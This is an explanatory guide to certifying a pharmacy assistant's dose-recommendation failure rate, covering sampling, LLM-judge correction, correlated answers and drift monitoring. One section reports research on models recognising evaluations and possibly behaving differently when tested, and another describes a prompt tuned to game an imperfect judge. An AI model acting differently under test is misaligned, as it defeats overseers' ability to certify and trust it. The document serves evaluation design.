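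The pharmacy certifies the new assistant with a pilot rather than old transcripts, because customers respond to what the assistant has just written. For a random sample of customers, the new assistant drafts each reply and a pharmacist reads it before the customer does. If a draft recommends a dose, the pharmacist replaces it and records a failure. Replacing the draft doesn't distort the count, because nothing later in the conversation can change that verdict. The wait for approval is a small difference from normal use and may affect how customers write.

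Like Jawad and colleagues, the pharmacy keeps three batches of data separate. It writes the prompt using old conversations, certifies it on three weeks of the pilot and keeps the fourth week for a final test. The bound holds without the final test, but the test can expose mistakes, such as a fault that sent some customers to the old assistant. If the true failure rate were 1%, seven or more failures in 300 conversations would occur about 3% of the time, so that result would be a reason to withhold the certificate.

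A random sample may contain very few long conversations where a customer keeps pressing for a dose. Similarly, real chats contain few rewriting requests with unusual combinations of goals, so Chang and colleagues sampled the possible goals evenly instead. The pharmacy can add a stress test on the same principle, covering every combination of short or long conversations, direct or indirect questions, and customers who do or don't accept a referral. This gives eight kinds of conversation. If 59 conversations of one kind are all clean, the 95% upper bound on that kind's failure rate is 5%. For all eight bounds to hold at once with 95% confidence, the pharmacy needs 99 clean conversations of each kind.

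A program can generate some of these conversations. *Lumos* can express an earlier method by Wang and colleagues that builds a graph linking questions with closely related meanings, then picks a random path through it. For the pharmacy, a path might lead from headaches to painkillers to what happens if one tablet doesn't help. Because the questions along a path don't depend on the assistant's replies, the pharmacy should report this result separately from the pilot's.

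### How many conversations to score

With a 1% limit on the failure rate, 299 conversations are enough if none fails. But planning for exactly 299 is risky, because even an assistant with a true failure rate of 0.3% has only a 41% chance of getting through them without a failure. A larger sample can allow a few failures and still support the same claim.

| Failures allowed | Conversations needed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.1% | At a true rate of 0.3% |
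|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 41% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 59% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% | 80% |
| 5 | 1,049 | over 99.9% | 90% |

In every row, an assistant with a true rate above 1% has less than a 5% chance of passing. With a larger sample, the pharmacy is less likely to reject a good prompt. It decides in advance to sample 1,049 conversations, at most one per customer.

### Programs, people and judges

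A program could flag every reply in which a number appears near "mg" or "tablets". Chang and colleagues used measures of this kind because the same text always gets the same score and anyone can trace the reason for it. With a less transparent scorer, an apparent error by the model might be the scorer's. But this program would wrongly flag a reply that mentions a box of 24 tablets, and it would miss a reply that agrees with an amount the customer suggested.

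Pharmacists understand the rule, but they are expensive and sometimes disagree. Agreement is usually measured as the share of replies that two people judge the same way, which is misleading when failures are rare. Suppose two pharmacists each flag 20 of 1,000 replies as failures, and ten of those replies are on both lists. They agree on 98% of all replies but disagree on 20 of the 30 that at least one of them flagged. A third pharmacist should settle those 20 without knowing who flagged them.

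Human readers also miss failures. If a single reader overlooks one failure in ten, a 1% bound on the rate of failures found becomes a 1.1% bound on the rate of failures that occurred. A second reader would reduce the misses to one in 100 if the two made independent mistakes, but they may well overlook the same subtle cases.

An LLM judge can read far more text than a pharmacist, but someone still has to measure its accuracy, often with very few human labels. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) checked a classifier against a sample of 60 replies. An AI assistant labelled all 60, and Kaplan labelled 20 of them. Even perfect agreement with a person on 20 replies would be compatible with an error rate of up to 14%.

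### Correcting the judge's mistakes

A judge's sensitivity is the share of failing answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it passes. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, and flags 4% of the assistant's answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that dates from 1978:

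true rate = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives (0.04 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.02/0.78, or about 2.6%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 26 fail. The judge catches roughly 20 of these and wrongly flags about 20 of the other 974, so about half of its flags are false.

The raw figure is too high here because acceptable answers far outnumber failing ones. If the true failure rate were above 9.1%, the same judge's missed failures would outnumber its false alarms, and the raw figure would be too low. Even if the assistant never failed, the judge would flag 2% of its answers.

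The correction treats the judge's accuracy as known, but the pharmacy has to estimate it from answers that people have labelled. Lee and colleagues give an interval that accounts for this uncertainty. The table applies it to 2,000 answers, of which the judge flagged 80.

| Method | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|
| Count every flag as a failure | 3.1% to 4.9% |
| Correct the rate and treat the judge's accuracy as known | 1.5% to 3.7% |
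| Estimate its accuracy from 50 failing and 200 acceptable answers | 0% to 5.1% |
| Estimate its accuracy from 50 failing and 2,000 acceptable answers | 1.3% to 4.1% |

The first interval is narrow but doesn't contain the corrected rate of 2.6%. In simulations by Lee and colleagues with a less accurate judge, intervals of this kind almost never contained the true value, while the corrected ones did about 95% of the time. The third interval is wide because a small error in the specificity has a large effect on the corrected rate when nearly all answers are acceptable. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the labelling work, a practitioner here would label about eight acceptable answers for every failing one.

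If pharmacists have time to label only 250 answers, they could skip the judge and score a random sample themselves, which would give a margin of error of about 2 percentage points instead of 3. Lee and colleagues made the same comparison on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None of the seven judges they tested there made better use of the labels than direct human scoring, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

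*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the judge's verdicts to test whether the true failure rate exceeds a limit, and tightens the passing threshold to allow for uncertainty about the judge's error rates. With the pharmacy's limit of 1%, the judge in the example would flag 2.78% of the answers from an assistant that fails at exactly that rate and 2% from one that never fails. To distinguish the two reliably, the pharmacy has to know the judge's specificity, the share of acceptable answers it passes, very precisely. Even with unlimited judge-scored answers, the pharmacy would need about 850 labelled acceptable answers for an even chance of certifying an assistant that never fails. A pharmacist could certify the same assistant without a judge by scoring 299 of its conversations.

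The judge is more useful as a first screen, with a pharmacist checking whatever it flags. False flags then take a little of the pharmacist's time but don't affect the result. Suppose the judge caught 40 of 50 known failures, so that its sensitivity is at least 66% with 97.5% confidence. If it screens 560 conversations and the pharmacist confirms no failures, the true failure rate is at most 1%, with 95% confidence overall. The pharmacist would have to read only about 11 conversations, plus whatever it took to assemble the 50 known failures.

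However, those 50 failures probably come from older prompts, and the new prompt may fail in subtler ways. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how much error can result from using an estimate of a judge's accuracy that was measured on other outputs. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was right 4.8 percentage points more often than Qwen 2.5. With Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma came out 12.7 points behind on the raw verdicts, and 33 points behind after a correction that assumed the judge was equally accurate for both models. If the pharmacy's judge catches only 40% of the new prompt's failures instead of 80%, a flagged rate of 4% means that 5.3% of answers fail, twice the corrected figure of 2.6%.

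A safer way to correct the judge's rate is to relabel a random part of the current sample. Say the judge flags 80 of 2,000 answers, or 4%, and a pharmacist rescores a random 500 of the 2,000. If the judge flagged 20 of those 500 and the pharmacist finds 13 failures, the judge overstated the rate by 7/500, or 1.4 points, and the corrected rate is again 2.6%. A refined version of this method held up best in Fiedler's comparison. But on the biology questions it put Gemma about 15 points ahead, which was the right direction but badly wrong in size. When a judge is that poor, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim instead of looking for a better formula.

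In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an unsure judge first searches the web and, if it is still unsure, refers the case to a person. The method bounds the share of wrong verdicts among those the judge gives. The pharmacy instead needs to know how many of the failures the judge catches. If 1% of answers fail, a judge that approves every answer is wrong only 1% of the time, yet it catches no failures.

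### Related answers and repeated runs

Several answers to the same question don't count as independent trials, but together they are usually worth more than one. Suppose the pharmacy writes 50 questions in six wordings each, which gives 300 answers. Let m be the number of answers per question and ρ the correlation between their results. For estimating an average, the answers are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

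independent ones. With ρ at 0.5, the 300 answers are worth about 86. If none fails, the bound on the failure rate is then about 3.4% instead of 1.0%.

Kaplan, who used six paraphrases of each question, handled this by resampling whole questions 10,000 times and measuring how much the result varied. That works for common behaviours, but if a sample has no failures, every resample also has none and the interval has zero width. The pharmacy can then count each question as one trial that fails if any wording fails, or use one randomly chosen wording per question.

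Repeated runs of the same question are useful for measuring consistency. The usual measure is pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts at a question succeed, averaged over questions:

pass^k = average of (1 − f(z))^k

where f(z) is the failure probability for question z. (The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, which is a much easier standard.) Consider two assistants that both fail 10% of the time on average. One fails each question with a probability of 10%, so its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 43%. The other always fails one question in ten and never fails the rest, so its pass^8 is 90%. A developer could repair the second assistant by finding the bad questions, while the first has no bad questions to find.

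To estimate pass^k, the pharmacy runs each question n times, where n is at least k, and calculates the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain no failure. If nine of ten attempts succeed and k is 5, half of the groups of five contain no failure, so the estimate is 0.5. Raising the observed success rate to the fifth power instead gives 0.59, and that method overestimates pass^k on average.

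The average failure rate also sets a lower bound on pass^k. For a given average, pass^k is lowest when every question has the same failure probability, so if the average is certified to be at most 1%, pass^10 is at least 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, for questions from the same source.

Kaplan ran every test twice on an unchanged model and called this a null test. The true difference between the two runs is zero, so any measured difference is noise. On questions about self-interested behaviour, the noise was typically about 3 percentage points. Very little of it came from the classifier, which gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it rescored the same replies.

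*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examines whether different judges agree with one another, whereas Kaplan examined whether one classifier agrees with itself. In a test of safety ratings with 141 answers and three judges, terms involving the judge accounted for 73% of the variance, and the wording of the judge's prompt alone for less than 0.5%. The two results are compatible, though they seem opposed, because a judge can be perfectly consistent and still apply the rule differently from other judges.

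Scoring more answers doesn't reduce that kind of error. In Messing's applications, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than they should have been, and the usual confidence intervals missed the true value more often as the sample grew. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Adding more prompts and repeated runs, at 120 times the original cost, gained only another 5%. Several judges can still share a mistake about doses, so the pharmacy also needs human labels.

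### When a good score is misleading

A prompt tuned against an imperfect judge can get a perfect score and still miss the objective. Suppose that 10% of replies fail under the old prompt. In 8% the assistant names an amount, which the judge always catches, and in 2% it only hints at one, which the judge always misses. An optimiser that tunes the prompt against this judge may remove all of the first kind and none of the second. The measured failure rate then falls from 8% to zero, while the true rate falls from 10% to 2%, still twice the 1% limit. Correcting for the judge's original sensitivity of 80% wouldn't reveal the remaining failures, because the judge no longer flags anything.

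The pharmacy can guard against this by using different scorers for tuning and certification. A pharmacist who hasn't seen the scoring rule could also read a random sample of passing conversations and note anything worrying. An assistant that passes by refusing everything would fail the usefulness objective. A developer can also get a flattering result by choosing a favorable judge or judge prompt. Messing found that averaging over several such choices reduced the room for this by about 43% on Chatbot Arena data.

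The assistant may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The models saw transcripts from a collection of 746 and answered up to five questions about where each came from. Their AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Guessing would give 0.5. Newer models did better than older ones from the same company.

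The results fit earlier evidence that Li and colleagues review. In 2025, Needham and colleagues reported values of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents. That same year, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model's stated awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that simple classifiers could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activations of all six models it studied, so the distinction is present even when nobody asks about it.

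The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Kaplan cites a 2025 experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to do so, which proves that it can happen. But Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. In Kaplan's own experiments, there was no sign that the questions that looked most like tests masked changes in behaviour. However, Kaplan also notes that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

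Even a modest effect would invalidate the pharmacy's certificate. Suppose the assistant fails in 0.2% of conversations it classifies as tests and 2% of others. If it classifies 80% of scripted conversations as tests and misclassifies 10% of real ones, it will fail in 0.56% of scripted conversations and 1.8% of real ones.

The pilot largely avoids this problem because its conversations are real, as long as the system prompt doesn't mention a pilot. The scripted stress test lacks this protection. The pharmacy could show the model a mix of scripted and pilot transcripts and ask which are tests, as Li and colleagues did. If the model can tell them apart, the pharmacy should treat a good result on the scripted ones with caution.

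### Changes after the test

A model accessed through an API can change while its name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared two tests of ChatGPT-5, both run through its API in 2025. In August, harmful behaviours such as sycophancy were about ten times as common as good ones such as pushing back, but by October the ratio had roughly reversed. A different group ran the August test, so differences in method might explain part of the reversal.

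*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) put the same questions to five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days from 13 September 2026. Three changes in the services shifted the answers with little or no visible sign. On six days, for example, Claude Sonnet 5 gave August instead of January 2026 as its training cutoff, and its other answers changed on exactly those days. Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral answers on five days in the week before its successor came out. The study tested consumer chat services, where the provider controls more of the settings than it does for a business customer, so such changes may be rarer for the pharmacy.

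The pharmacy can also change its assistant's behavior by adjusting a setting. Kaplan trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical answers, 75% of them subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, it gave harmful advice on 2% of new medical questions. With reasoning switched off, the same model did so on 42%. A pharmacy that certified its assistant with reasoning on and later switched it off to save money could be running a much less safe system. Kaplan's model was small and deliberately damaged, but a customer can't rule out a milder version of the problem in a rented model.

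Dose recommendations are too rare to reveal a change quickly, so the pharmacy should also track a more common behavior, such as how often the assistant refers the customer to a pharmacist. It can measure this by running the same 400 questions each night. If the usual referral rate is 30%, a comparison of two nights has an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 9 percentage points. Detecting a change half that size takes four times as many questions. Comparing the two nights' answers question by question usually makes it possible to detect smaller changes. When no change appears, the pharmacy should follow Kaplan and state how large a change the comparison could have missed.

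A pharmacist should also score 100 randomly chosen live conversations every week, and the assistant should be suspended if two fail in the same week. If the true failure rate is 0.2%, this rule raises a false alarm in 1.7% of weeks, or about once a year. If the rate jumps to 3%, the rule has an 81% chance of raising the alarm within a week. A smaller rise, to just over 1%, could go unnoticed for longer, so the certificate also needs an expiry date.

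| Event | What the pharmacy does |
|---|---|
| The provider replaces the model, or the nightly questions suggest that it has | Suspends the certificate and runs a new pilot |
| Someone edits the prompt or changes the temperature, the reasoning setting or the tools | Runs a new pilot before release |
| The scoring rule changes | Rescores the stored conversations under the new rule |
| The mix of customers or products changes | Draws a new sample |
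| Two live failures occur in one week | Suspends the assistant and investigates |
| Three months pass | Renews the certificate on new conversations |

The pharmacy can rescore old conversations only if the assistant hasn't changed. If the pharmacy rewrites the rule because of failures it saw in those conversations, it needs new conversations. Each renewal has its own 5% chance of error, so a pharmacy that wants a 5% chance of error for the whole year's certificates together has to divide that 5% among them.

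### What the pharmacy may claim

Fiedler's checklist for judge-based results asks evaluators to report what they measured, whether they corrected it, how accurate the judge was and which sources of uncertainty the interval includes. A claim based on human scoring needs much the same information. Suppose that two of the 1,049 conversations in the pilot fail. The upper bound is then 0.6%, and the pharmacy could publish this statement:

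> Between 2 and 22 November 2026, the pharmacy scored 1,049 randomly selected conversations that customers had started in English on its website, at most one per customer. Two pharmacists read each conversation, and a third settled disagreements. Under the published scoring rule, the assistant recommended a dose in two of them. With 95% confidence, at most 0.6% of such conversations contain a dose recommendation, provided the pharmacists scored correctly. This result applies to version 14 of the system prompt, the model version and settings listed below, and a similar mix of customers and questions. It doesn't cover deliberate attempts to make the assistant break the rule. The certificate expires on 22 February 2027, or earlier if any of these conditions changes.

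The pharmacy's marketing department might prefer something shorter:

> Our assistant never gives dosing advice. AI testing on 6,000 questions has proved it 99.9% safe.

"Never" is false because the assistant did so twice in the pilot. If the 6,000 questions are 1,000 questions in six wordings, the effective sample is smaller than 6,000. The 99.9% is the share of answers that an LLM judge passed, but the statement omits the judge's sensitivity and the rule it applied. "Safe" also covers behavior that nobody scored, such as advising someone to stop taking a prescribed medicine. Without a model version or date, a customer can't tell whether the assistant they are using is the one that was tested.
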